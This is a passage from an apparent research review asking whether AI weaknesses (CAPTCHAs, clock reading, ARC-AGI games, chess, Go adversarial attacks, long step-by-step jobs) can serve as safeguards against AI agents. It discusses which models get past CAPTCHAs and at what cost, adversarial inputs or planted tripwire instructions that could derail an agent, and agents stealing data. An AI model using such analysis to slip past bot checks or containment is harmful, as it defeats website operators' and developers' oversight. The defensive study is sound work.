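GPT-5's written reasoning suggests that it understood the task in two puzzles but failed at measuring or seeing. In one, it correctly described how to follow the car's route, then placed the dot about 700 pixels from the end. In the other, it listed the dice panel by panel and added up its figures correctly, but answered 92 when the true total was 69. It had apparently counted the sides of some dice, or counted some dice twice.

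Results on the fifth type show how easily a test can understate a model's ability. GPT-5 solved 30% of these puzzles from instructions alone and none after seeing worked examples. Wang and colleagues examined four of the failures and found that GPT-5 had mistaken the example picture for the puzzle, describing the same night-time street festival each time. There were only about 21 puzzles of each type, so a few mistakes like this can also shift the results substantially.

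Wang and colleagues then used what they had learned to redesign a puzzle that GPT-5 passed more than 95% of the time. The original asks visitors to select the squares that show a certain animal. The new version asks them to click on every visible eye of the animal, to within 15 pixels. Some animals are in profile, so a model that marks two eyes on every animal will click on a cheek. The pass rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all fell to 0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still passed 23.3% of the time and the open model Qwen3-VL 20%, so an attacker using either of those models could already sometimes get past the new puzzle when it was introduced.

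Difficulty with precise pointing is also an awkward weakness to rely on. Every agent that operates a computer has to turn "the button on the left" into coordinates, so developers have a strong commercial reason to improve this skill and much less reason to teach a model to count dice.

### Puzzles that an agent has to operate

A model that can interpret a picture may still be unable to solve the puzzle on a live web page. Liu and colleagues designed the 27 families of Next-Gen CAPTCHAs around five such gaps between people and agents, and produced 519 test puzzles. Four models attempted all 519, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted a subset of 135 because they were slow and expensive.

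GPT-5.2 scored highest, solving 8 of 135 puzzles (5.9%). Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 3.0%, and the other three models 1.3% or less. Allowing more reasoning helped only slightly. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 0.6% at its lowest reasoning setting to 3.2% at its highest. Running GPT-5.2 cost $3,122, or about $390 for each puzzle solved. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human solver costs between half a cent and two cents per CAPTCHA, so in early 2026 it would have been far cheaper for an attacker to hire people.

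Liu and colleagues tested the puzzles on two groups of people. Regular computer users with a computing background solved 98.8% of 268 puzzles, in about 31 seconds on average. Eight people without that background, two of them with only a primary-school education so far, solved 85.2% of 216. A participant in their eighties had the lowest score, 66.7%. The second group is small, but it is more like a typical website's visitors.

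Some of the agents' failures came from their equipment, which mostly showed them one screenshot per step. Ten of the 27 puzzle families use animated pictures, and in several of these the shape is visible only when it moves against a noisy background, so no single frame shows it. GPT-5.2 solved none of its 50 puzzles in these ten families. Rmus and colleagues suspected that the same limitation caused agents' trouble with motion.

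The results also depended on the software the model used to control the browser. Liu and colleagues compared three such programs with the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. It solved 1.5% of the subset with Browser-Use, the program behind the main results, and 0% and 4.4% with the other two. Zhang and colleagues criticise Browser-Use because it cannot make some fine movements. They point to another test, MirrorCAPTCHA, on which every agent using Browser-Use scored zero on 6 of 18 puzzle types, so such scores partly reflect the limits of the software.

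Very different results came from Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification". HLL appeared in June 2026 and has ten families of puzzle:

- typing out distorted text;
- clicking objects in a photograph in a given order;
- clicking icons in a given order;
- moving a slider until a gap closes;
- dragging a jigsaw piece into place;
- choosing the patch missing from a picture;
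- selecting all the images of a given category;
- swapping misplaced tiles to restore a picture;
- moving pieces on a small board to make five in a row;
- solving small problems in logic and arithmetic.

Song and colleagues ran eight models as agents in a simulated web page. Each agent could look and act repeatedly for up to 20 minutes, far longer than a website would normally wait. On pages with nothing but the puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70.0%. The weakest three models averaged about 20% or less.

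| Average pass rate | Clean pages (10 families) | Cluttered pages (10 families) | Hard variants (5 families) | Checks on the process (8 families) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

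The 20-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 comes from a few CAPTCHA families. Both models scored 96% or more on text, jigsaws, missing patches and image categories. GPT-5.4 did worse on restoring pictures from tiles (36.5% against 96.5%), clicking objects in order in photographs (43.5% against 96.5%) and sliders (68.5% against 98.3%). A defender who had tested only GPT-5.4 might have chosen tile puzzles as a barrier, but Claude Opus 4.6 would have solved nearly all of them.

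A barrier has to stop the best model an attacker can get for each type of puzzle. By that standard, only two of the ten puzzle families were still difficult on clean pages. The best model on board puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 88% of them, and no model did better than 55.5% at clicking icons in order. At least one model scored above 96% on each of the other eight families.

Song and colleagues conclude that agents are not yet reliable substitutes for people on protected websites. That is fair for someone who wants an agent to make a booking without fuss, but a 90.0% pass rate means the barrier no longer keeps agents out of the website. HLL has no human baseline, so it is unclear whether people would do better. People scored 93.3% on Luo and colleagues' puzzles and 86.4% on Google's.

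Song and colleagues found that placing the puzzle in a busy web page, sometimes with decoy buttons, gave only modest protection. Some agents clicked on the surroundings, or where the puzzle would have been on a clean page. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by about 11 points, and GPT-5.4's did not fall.

Making the puzzles harder had a larger effect. For five puzzle families, Song and colleagues narrowed the margin for error, blurred the wrong answers, scrambled more tiles or added more images to search. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell to 62.0%, from about 98% on the ordinary versions. But narrower margins and blurrier pictures are difficult for people too, and without human scores we can't tell whether the changes widened the gap between people and models or made the puzzles harder for everyone.

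### Checking how the agent reached the answer

The largest drop came when Song and colleagues also checked how the agent reached its answer. For eight of the families, they recorded what the agent did on the page and rejected even correct answers if the record looked wrong. A slider or jigsaw piece had to move along a continuous path. When an agent clicked on several targets, its clicks could not all land at suspiciously similar distances from the centres. Agents also failed if they kept repeating the same wrong selection or made moves on a board that broke the rules.

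Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8% on these eight families, and GPT-5.4 fell from 65.8% to 26.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell the least, from 71.3% to 45.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 restored 96.5% of the tile pictures on clean pages, but none of its restorations passed the checks.

With these checks, a CAPTCHA can help detect models as well as block them. HLL's results suggest that detection is the more promising use, because the checks still flagged the models that were best at solving the puzzles. But Song and colleagues did not test the checks on people, so it is unknown what share of honest visitors would fail, including those who use touchscreens or assistive software. A jump in a slider's path may also come from the program that moves the pointer, which a developer can change without improving the model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not reproduce the full bot detection that real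 websites use.

Results for single families should also be read with caution. GPT-5.4 restored 36.5% of tile pictures without the checks and 50.3% with them. Checks can only turn successes into failures, so the rise must come from chance or differences between batches of puzzles. GPT-5.4 likewise did better at sliders on cluttered pages (100%) than on clean ones (68.5%). Claude Opus 4.6's average fall of 64 points across eight families is much too large to explain this way.

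### The puzzle types that stayed hard

The best-supported weakness is difficulty clicking icons in order. This task was among Wang and colleagues' five hard types and had the lowest average of any family in HLL, at 21.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 55.5% of the time on clean pages, 38.3% on cluttered ones and 20.3% with the checks. The difficulty is oddly narrow, because the same model clicked objects in photographs in the right order 96.5% of the time. Even a 55.5% success rate is too high for a barrier that allows a second attempt.

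Models also failed CAPTCHAs that require exact counting. Besides the dice, Wang and colleagues tested seven models on puzzles that involve counting the holes in shapes, and the models failed all 140 attempts in total. Liu and colleagues tested six models on their own family of hole-counting puzzles, and all six scored zero. People solved all of Liu and colleagues' hole-counting puzzles in the first of the two human tests.

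The third group is puzzles with moving pictures, subject to the reservation about screenshots. By contrast, several skills that looked safe to build CAPTCHAs on in 2025 were no longer safe by mid-2026, at least against the best model. Wang and colleagues had recommended precise positioning as a defence, but Claude Opus 4.6 later scored about 98% on both sliders and jigsaws. Those puzzles differ from the ones Wang and colleagues used and may allow larger errors, so the comparison is only suggestive.

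### Why a low pass rate is a poor guide to the next model

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 3.0% of Liu and colleagues' puzzles. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90.0% of those in HLL. The newer model was better, and the software was different, but most of the gap presumably comes from the choice of puzzles. Kharlamova and colleagues' survey of other CAPTCHA tests from 2025 has the same spread. The best model scored 0% on one built from visual illusions and 99.5% on MCA-Bench, a collection of 20 puzzle types, where people scored 98.0%. (The makers of MCA-Bench trained models separately for each type, so the 99.5% is not a typical result for a general model.)

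Liu and colleagues drafted candidate puzzle families, made about 20 puzzles of each, and gave them to Gemini 3 Flash. They kept a family only if Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of its puzzles and people solved more than 90%. This is a reasonable way to build a CAPTCHA for immediate use, but it largely determined Gemini 3 Flash's low score before the final test began.

The filtering alone does not explain the low scores, because the other five models had no part in it and also failed, and most scores were far below the 30% limit. So the strongest models of early 2026 shared these weaknesses, and a website that installed the puzzles that month would have stopped nearly all of them.

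A puzzle that the filter keeps may not stop the next model. A model may fail a puzzle because it lacks an ability that will take years to develop, or because of a small habit, such as clicking too soon. Either cause produces a pass rate near zero, so the filter keeps both kinds of puzzle, and the pass rate doesn't show which kind a puzzle is.

Some of the failures had small causes. In Liu and colleagues' "Red Dot" family, the solver has to click on dots as they appear. Gemini 3 Flash passed 15% of the time without a hint and 100% of the time with a short written hint about how to approach the task. Hints for most other families did little or nothing, which is some evidence that those weaknesses have deeper causes, although a hint cannot help a model that never receives the moving picture.

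Zhang and colleagues found an even more trivial cause of failure in a small open model that averaged 11.4% on their puzzles before training: mostly, it was not submitting its answers. It scored 56.6% on the four puzzle types that submit the answer automatically, but never above 0.5% on any of the sixteen that require pressing a button. The average alone would have suggested that the model could not see the puzzles properly.

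The selection effect applies equally to Wang and colleagues' animal-eyes puzzle, which they designed after studying how a particular group of models failed and then tested on the same group. The fall from 95% to 0% shows that a designer who knows a model's faults can exploit them, but it doesn't predict how a model with different faults would perform. The 23.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests how much results can vary even between models of the same year.

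Liu and colleagues respond by continually generating new puzzles. This prevents an attacker from memorising the answers, but it does not help once a model has learned the skill that a family of puzzles tests. The defender then has to find another weakness, check that ordinary people do not share it, and build a new family around it. Liu and colleagues do not say how many candidate families their filter rejected, a number that would show how hard such weaknesses have become to find.

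Redesigning the pictures while keeping the task the same looks even weaker. In a September 2026 study, a solver recovered from every monthly redesign over a simulated year (cited in Schneier, 2026, *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*).

A fairer test of how long a weakness lasts would fix the puzzles first and then try new models on them as they are released. For CAPTCHAs, Zhang and colleagues' results come closest to this, because they cover 20 puzzle types that Luo and colleagues had chosen more than a year earlier. On those types, the best general model has closed about half of the original gap between models and people.

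## Repeated tests of successive models on spatial reasoning and chess

Outside security, several research groups have each run a fixed test on new models as they came out. Unless stated otherwise, the models below worked without code, search or other programs.

### Lines, clocks and unfamiliar games

Karpathy's 2024 example, overlapping circles, also appears in BlindTest, a set of seven simple visual tasks from *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024). Models had to count how often two lines cross, say whether two circles touch, name the circled letter in a word, and follow coloured paths on a small subway map. They also had to count overlapping shapes, nested squares, and the rows and columns of a grid. Four leading models averaged 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.8%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues assumed that people would score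 100%.

Scores on individual tasks varied widely around the average. Models scored 31% to 58% at counting paths between two stations, but 76% to 94% on the two-circle task, where guessing would score 50%. So the famous example was one of the tasks models did best on. Even in 2024 it would have been useless as a barrier against Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answered correctly 94% of the time.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also looked for the cause. Most models did better, some almost perfectly, when the shapes were further apart. In two small open models, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the numbers that the image-processing component produces. It judged whether circles touched and whether lines crossed with at least 99.47% accuracy. In those models, those numbers contained the necessary detail, but the language component failed to use it. Such a weakness is probably easier to train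 away than one caused by missing information.

BlindTest has been less useful for tracking the strongest models since then. Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, a list of scores from April 2026, covers only small models. The best of these, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, scored 61.9%, and GPT-5 Nano scored 40.2%. Both did worse than the best model of 2024.

The record is clearer for reading analogue clocks. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* describes the first results of ClockBench, which Alek Safar built from 180 newly drawn clocks so that models could not have seen them in training. Five people answered 89.1% of the questions correctly, while the best of eleven models answered 13.3%. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the best score had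 risen to 50.6% by April 2026, achieved by GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6 came last on the same test, although it had solved 90.0% of the CAPTCHAs in HLL.

More reasoning did not reliably help models read clocks. On an earlier leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the chat version of GPT-5 scored 32.8%, while the versions that reason at length scored 11.1%. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL fell from 39.4% to 14.4% when it reasoned first. The models seem to make their mistake in seeing the hands, before they start to reason about the time.

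The biggest change came on the ARC-AGI tests, run by the ARC Prize foundation. The first version, from 2019, consists of the coloured-grid puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro overtook the average person. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people can solve all of them.

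In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. With that software and the highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

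| Test | People | Earlier score | Latest score | Lifetime of the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlindTest | 100% (assumed) | 77.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | 61.9%, Qwen3-VL-8B, April 2026 (small models only) | Unknown |
| ClockBench | 89–91% | 13.3%, best of 11 models, 2025 | 50.6%, GPT-5.4, April 2026 | Had not ended by April 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% on average | 41%, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 75%, Gemini 3 Pro, January 2026 | About six years |
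| ARC-AGI-3 | Can solve all games | 0.43%, GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | About six months |

### Weaknesses that ended and tests that became harder

OpenAI's o3 achieved a breakthrough score on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 three months later, and ARC-AGI-3 followed a year after that. ARC Prize deliberately replaces its tests to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people. Models caught up with people on the grid puzzles, and the foundation moved on to games that also demand exploration. Someone who read every year that "AI fails the ARC test" might therefore wrongly conclude that a single weakness had lasted from 2019 to 2026.

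A website can also switch to a harder test, but only if its visitors can pass it quickly. Neither ARC-AGI-1 nor ARC-AGI-3 would have made a practical CAPTCHA, even while models were failing it. A single ARC-AGI-1 puzzle would turn away about a third of visitors. ARC Prize's volunteers attempted about nine ARC-AGI-3 games in a 90-minute session, which is about ten minutes per game.

The lifetimes in the table range from six months to six years, and they are hard to average. Leaving out weaknesses that have not ended, such as clock reading, makes the average too short. The end date also depends on the test setup. If ARC Prize had published only the result with written notes, the weakness on ARC-AGI-3 would still count as open, at 62.7%. Lifetimes are counted from the first report of a weakness. Models presumably misread clocks long before Safar tested them, but this count suits a defender,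 who cannot build a safeguard on a weakness before knowing about it.

A safeguard can also fail long before models overcome the weakness it relies on. Suppose a website had built a CAPTCHA from ClockBench questions on the day of the first results. The best model, with a pass rate of 13.3%, would have had a 51% chance of getting through within five independent attempts. By April 2026, the best pass rate was 50.6%, which would have raised that chance to 97%. The CAPTCHA would have been worth little from the start, even though people still read clocks far better than any model did.

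### Why a text-trained model makes illegal chess moves

Chess involves space in a different way, because a language model usually receives the game as a list of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6", with no picture of the board. To work out the position after thirty moves by each side, the model has to apply all sixty in order. One mistake can leave a piece on the wrong square for the rest of the game.

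Training on text rewards the model for predicting what usually comes next, and familiar patterns are often enough for that. In a popular chess opening, thousands of recorded games continue in the same few ways, so the likely continuation is almost always legal. Later in the game, the players usually reach a position that nobody has recorded, and a bishop move that was common in similar games may be illegal because a pawn is in the way.

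Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested this explanation. They prepared 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- well-known positions, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games;
- unrecorded positions, which they reached by playing ten random legal moves for each side;
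- strange positions, in which they scattered both kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random.

The models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, had to suggest the best move. Illegal moves became much more common as the positions became less familiar, although the rules are the same in every position. In the scattered positions, models that used little or no reasoning did about as badly as a program that picks legal moves at random, partly because the scoring counts an illegal move as a lost game.

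Pleiss and colleagues gave the models the whole position each time, in a standard one-line code that records what stands on every square. The models still had trouble working out what was legal. Forgetting cannot explain these errors, because there was no earlier game to remember.

*ChessBench* (2026), a public leaderboard summary written by the AI model Claude, reports that 8% of the moves made by a version of Claude Opus were legal without a list of legal moves, and 73% were legal with one. It treats this as strong evidence that models fail to keep track of the board. But the result is equally consistent with a model that tracks the board correctly and miscalculates which moves are legal, as *ChessBench* partly acknowledges. Neither explanation accounts for the 27% of moves that were still illegal when the model only had to choose from the list.

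Reasoning helps too, because a model can write out the position and check a move before playing it. Pleiss and colleagues found that reasoning helped GPT-5, but that each extra piece of reasoning helped less in unfamiliar positions.

### Chess strength and illegal moves since 2024

The *LLM Chess* project began in 2024 by testing models against a program that chooses its moves at random, and most could barely compete. In the project's paper, *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), each model played 30 games against this program and could ask for the board and a list of legal moves on every turn. Models without special training in reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average and lost 71.9% by breaking the rules of the game or of the test. Reasoning models won 45.4% and lost 24.4% by breaking the rules.

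GPT-4o won one of thirty games and drew 27. It could keep making legal moves until the game reached its limit but could hardly ever deliver checkmate. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, won all thirty at a medium reasoning setting, as a person with a little chess experience would expect to do. The weakness therefore lasted about a year from the project's first report.

The project then moved to a harder opponent, a chess program with adjustable strength, and estimated the models' Elo ratings. Elo is a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated R should score, per game against an opponent rated Rₒ,

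E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rₒ − R)/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%. In Kolasani and colleagues' tests, o3 at a low reasoning setting reached 758, slightly above the average player on the website chess.com. Saplin, in *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, added in September 2025 that GPT-5 could beat an average player there.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed the help, so models received the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. Each pair of leading models from February 2026 played 40 games on Kaggle, a competition platform that Google owns. A model that suggested an illegal move was told only that the move was invalid, and after four failed attempts on one turn it lost the game.

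Gemini 3 Pro came first with 1325 points and Gemini 3 Flash second with 1297, on a scale that gives the weakest model zero. OpenAI's o3 had 1009, its newer GPT-5.2 had 933, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. By the Elo formula, Gemini 3 Pro should score 99.8% of the points against Claude Opus 4.5, which was then among the strongest models for general work. Chess strength does not follow general ability closely, and a developer's newer model may play slightly worse than its older one. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports a large improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.

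*ChessBench* has figures from July 2026. It multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games without an illegal move, and the product sets an upper limit on how many games contain an illegal move.

| Model | ChessBench rating | Games with an illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1149 | at most 19.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1119 | at most 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1029 | at most 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | below 1015 | at most 23.6% |
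| o3 | below 1015 | at most 28.4% |

The summary's own figures suggest that illegal moves are not the main cause of the models' weak play, although it says they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rating even though it may break the rules twice as often as GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 stopped forfeiting 8.5% of its games and scored half a point in each instead, its rating against equal opponents would rise by only about 30 points. A wrong idea of the board can also lead to legal blunders, so its full effect is probably larger. Even so, most of the gap to a grandmaster, rated 2500 or more, must come from poor moves.

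These three sets of ratings do not form a trend, because the opponents, rules and scales all differ. Models look weaker in other tests than in LLM Chess. *ChessArena* (Jincheng Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, and none beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur. All these results predate GPT-6 Astra, so they may considerably understate how well current models play.

By 2025, the best models could probably play chess as well as casual players, at least when given a list of legal moves. They still make illegal moves far more often than people who know the rules. Only the illegal moves are an odd weakness, since people also find it hard to play chess well. On Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), the best model solved fewer than 40% of 100 new puzzles in December 2025, but five experienced players, rated 1700 to 2400, solved only 40% to 75% of a somewhat harder sample.

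"Without tools" is also becoming harder to define. Researchers at Princeton built a language model called Queen around a network from a chess program, and it plays at an Elo rating of 2697. Without the network, it plays at 514 and lost all 32 of its games, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). A test that forbids outside programs would not exclude Queen, because the chess network is part of the model.

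### What a trend can predict

Forecasts of when models will match people at reading clocks depend on which models are compared, even though clock reading looks like a good case for a forecast, with scores above zero but still below the human level. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 11.1% at a high reasoning setting. In April 2026 GPT-5.4 scored 50.6%, halfway from there to the human score of 90.1%. A straight line through those two points reaches the human score in December 2026. But the chat version of GPT-5 had scored 32.8%, and a line from that score through GPT-5.4's doesn't reach the human score until autumn 2027. A forecaster who followed Anthropic's models, the latest of which ranked last, might conclude that the weakness was permanent.

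The best score from any developer is the one that matters to a defender, but it follows a less regular trend because the leading developer changes and developers have different priorities. Two or three data points are also too few to estimate the forecast's error. At most, such a trend line can serve as a warning that the weakness is disappearing.

A score near zero does not show how close a model is to succeeding. A player who has worked out half of a game's rules may still fail the game, so ability can grow for some time before the score does. On ARC-AGI-3, a score of 0.43% in spring 2026 was followed by 99.9% in September. ARC Prize called Astra's result a "noticeable step-function change". It had predicted that even an AI able to solve the games would need many more actions than people, but that prediction was wrong.

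Slow progress on one kind of unfamiliar task does not guarantee that unfamiliar tasks in general will remain difficult for years, even if that seems a reasonable inference. Pleiss and colleagues found that from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, each generation brought a smaller improvement in chess than the one before, especially in unfamiliar positions. Within a year of the chess experiments on GPT-5, Astra solved nearly all the games in ARC-AGI-3, which are designed to be unfamiliar. Chess positions and puzzle games are different, and slow progress in one is compatible with a leap in the other, so a trend on one test is a poor basis for a safeguard that depends on performance in another.

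Targeted training is the main reason for sudden jumps that an outsider cannot foresee. Jincheng Liu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on chess, and its play came close to that of much larger reasoning models. The small model that Zhang and colleagues trained on CAPTCHAs overtook the large general ones. Nobody could have predicted either improvement from the old scores, because each came from somebody's decision to work on the task.

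A public test makes such a decision more likely. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 as one of the model's main achievements. Outsiders can't tell how much of the jump came from practice on similar games and how much from a general improvement. Either way, the new model gets past a safeguard that relies on the old weakness. Weaknesses that nobody advertises or profits from fixing may last longer, which fits some developers' slow progress in chess. But fixing a weakness is profitable when a safeguard relies on it to protect something valuable.

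A defender should therefore test each new frontier model on the day it comes out, on the exact task that the safeguard uses and with the best available software. The trend in scores can help the defender decide when to start building a replacement, but it doesn't justify skipping the next test.

### Go programs and weaknesses found by search

The strongest counterexample to this comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the superhuman program that lost 97% of its games to a specially trained opponent, has a weakness that remained after repeated attempts to fix it.

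In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), the opponent won by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudged, rather than by playing well. In the best-known version, the cyclic attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the opponent's stones. The opponent then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board at once.

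The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without being retrained against them. Human experts learned to use it unaided to beat the programs consistently. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that the underlying weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had been trained against the attack.

Two years later, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first trained the program on positions that people had constructed to show the trap, the second let attacker and defender improve in turn over many rounds, and the third replaced the type of network inside the program. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none stopped a new opponent trained specifically against the improved program. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variants of the cyclic one. The weakness had therefore lasted at least nineteen months,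 even though a Go program can play unlimited practice games and the rules settle who won.

KataGo's weakness is harder to find and fix than poor clock reading. Any ordinary test reveals that a model reads clocks badly, and its developer can then collect examples and train on them. KataGo does very well on average because normal opponents almost never create the positions that defeat it. Finding those positions takes a second program that plays KataGo repeatedly and keeps the tactics that work. When the developer fixes KataGo's play in the positions found so far, a new search finds others.

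As a safeguard, such a weakness would have one advantage over a puzzle, which stops only an agent that has to solve it. An input found by search might derail an agent that merely encounters it, whatever the agent is trying to do. For language models, the closest equivalent is text or an image that reliably causes errors. The planted instructions in some tripwires work in a similar way.

The defender would also need a copy of the model, or at least be able to query it many thousands of times. A developer has this access to its own models, but a website's operator does not know which model the next visitor uses. An exact copy is not always necessary, though, as the transfer of the Go attack between programs suggests.

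Tseng and colleagues' results support the claim that a new search could still find another attack, but not the broader claim that the same weakness lasts. A fixed trap from 2022 might have failed against a defended program of 2024, because some defences stopped the old attacks. Someone using such traps against an AI model would therefore have to repeat the search after every update to the model and replace the trap each time. Go also gives the attacker half of the moves, whereas an agent in a computer network can leave a suspicious page, start again, or have another program read the page first.

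If a developer contains its own model this way, anyone else who finds the input can use it too. Customers will not want an agent that a stranger can derail, and most developers will try to remove such weaknesses for that reason alone. A derailed agent also may not stop. KataGo went on playing after it had misjudged the board, and an agent with access to real systems might go on acting.

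## Long step-by-step work and the need to reason in writing

Most of the tests so far take only a few steps. An agent stealing data from a company might need hundreds, and one wrong step could ruin the attempt. Frontier models have often failed at long jobs made entirely of easy steps, which people find tedious but not hard. A defender might hope that this odd weakness would spoil dangerous plans without anyone having to add a puzzle to block them.

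### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a job right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the job. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. This falls to one half at

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to one half | Chance of finishing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 95% |

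When a model's accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, a test of single steps would barely show the improvement, but a 500-step job goes from almost certain to fail to likely to succeed. The success rate on such a job stays near zero until accuracy per step approaches 99%, and the weakness then disappears within about one more percentage point. A defender who watched only the long jobs would therefore get little warning. The error rate per step is a better guide, since each halving of it roughly doubles the length of job the model can finish.

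Even the first row offers less protection than it seems to, because an agent that finishes a 500-step job 0.7% of the time has a 48% chance of finishing it at least once in 100 independent attempts.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to explain why progress on short tests can seem to be slowing while models take on ever longer work. The research organisation METR measures how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes with 50% success. That task length had been doubling about every seven months. Each doubling requires the model to halve its error rate per step, for example from 1% to 0.5% and then to 0.25%, so the gains in accuracy shrink as the tasks grow.

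For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, METR estimated a length of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR (2026) has since changed its set of tasks, which slightly changes what the figure measures.

The formula can underestimate or overestimate a model's chance of finishing a real job. The estimate is too low if the model can notice and repair its mistakes. A model with 99% accuracy per step that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes performs like one with 99.9%. The estimate can also be too low when jobs differ in difficulty. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step on half of its jobs and 90% on the rest averages about 95%, which gives a 0.6% chance of completing 100 steps under the formula. The model would actually complete 45% of the jobs, nearly all of them from the easier half. The estimate is too high if accuracy falls as a job goes on, which may happen because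 the model has more text to keep track of or because earlier mistakes lead to later ones.

### Apple's puzzles and the dispute over them

The best-known experiment on long jobs is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose size could be adjusted. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. Each model attempted each size 25 times.

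Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The models' success rate began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell to nearly zero as more were added. Giving the models the solution method did not help, even though they then only had to carry it out. Near the point of collapse, they began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of room to write more.

Critics replied that the test itself caused much of this. A solution for fifteen disks has 32,767 moves, and a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than two tokens per move. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that the same kinds of model did very well at fifteen disks when they could write a program that prints the moves. It adds that a long solution is not necessarily difficult, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi is trivial to work out. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects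 that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this and dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people. But they pointed out that the failures started well within the output limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at about move 40 of 255. In River Crossing, models mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

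The output limit therefore does not explain the collapse, but accumulated errors explain much of it. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. A constant error rate of 0.7% per move would produce that score, and would give about 3% for nine disks and 0.1% for ten, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. On a graph, those scores would look like a sudden loss of ability, even though only the number of moves had changed.

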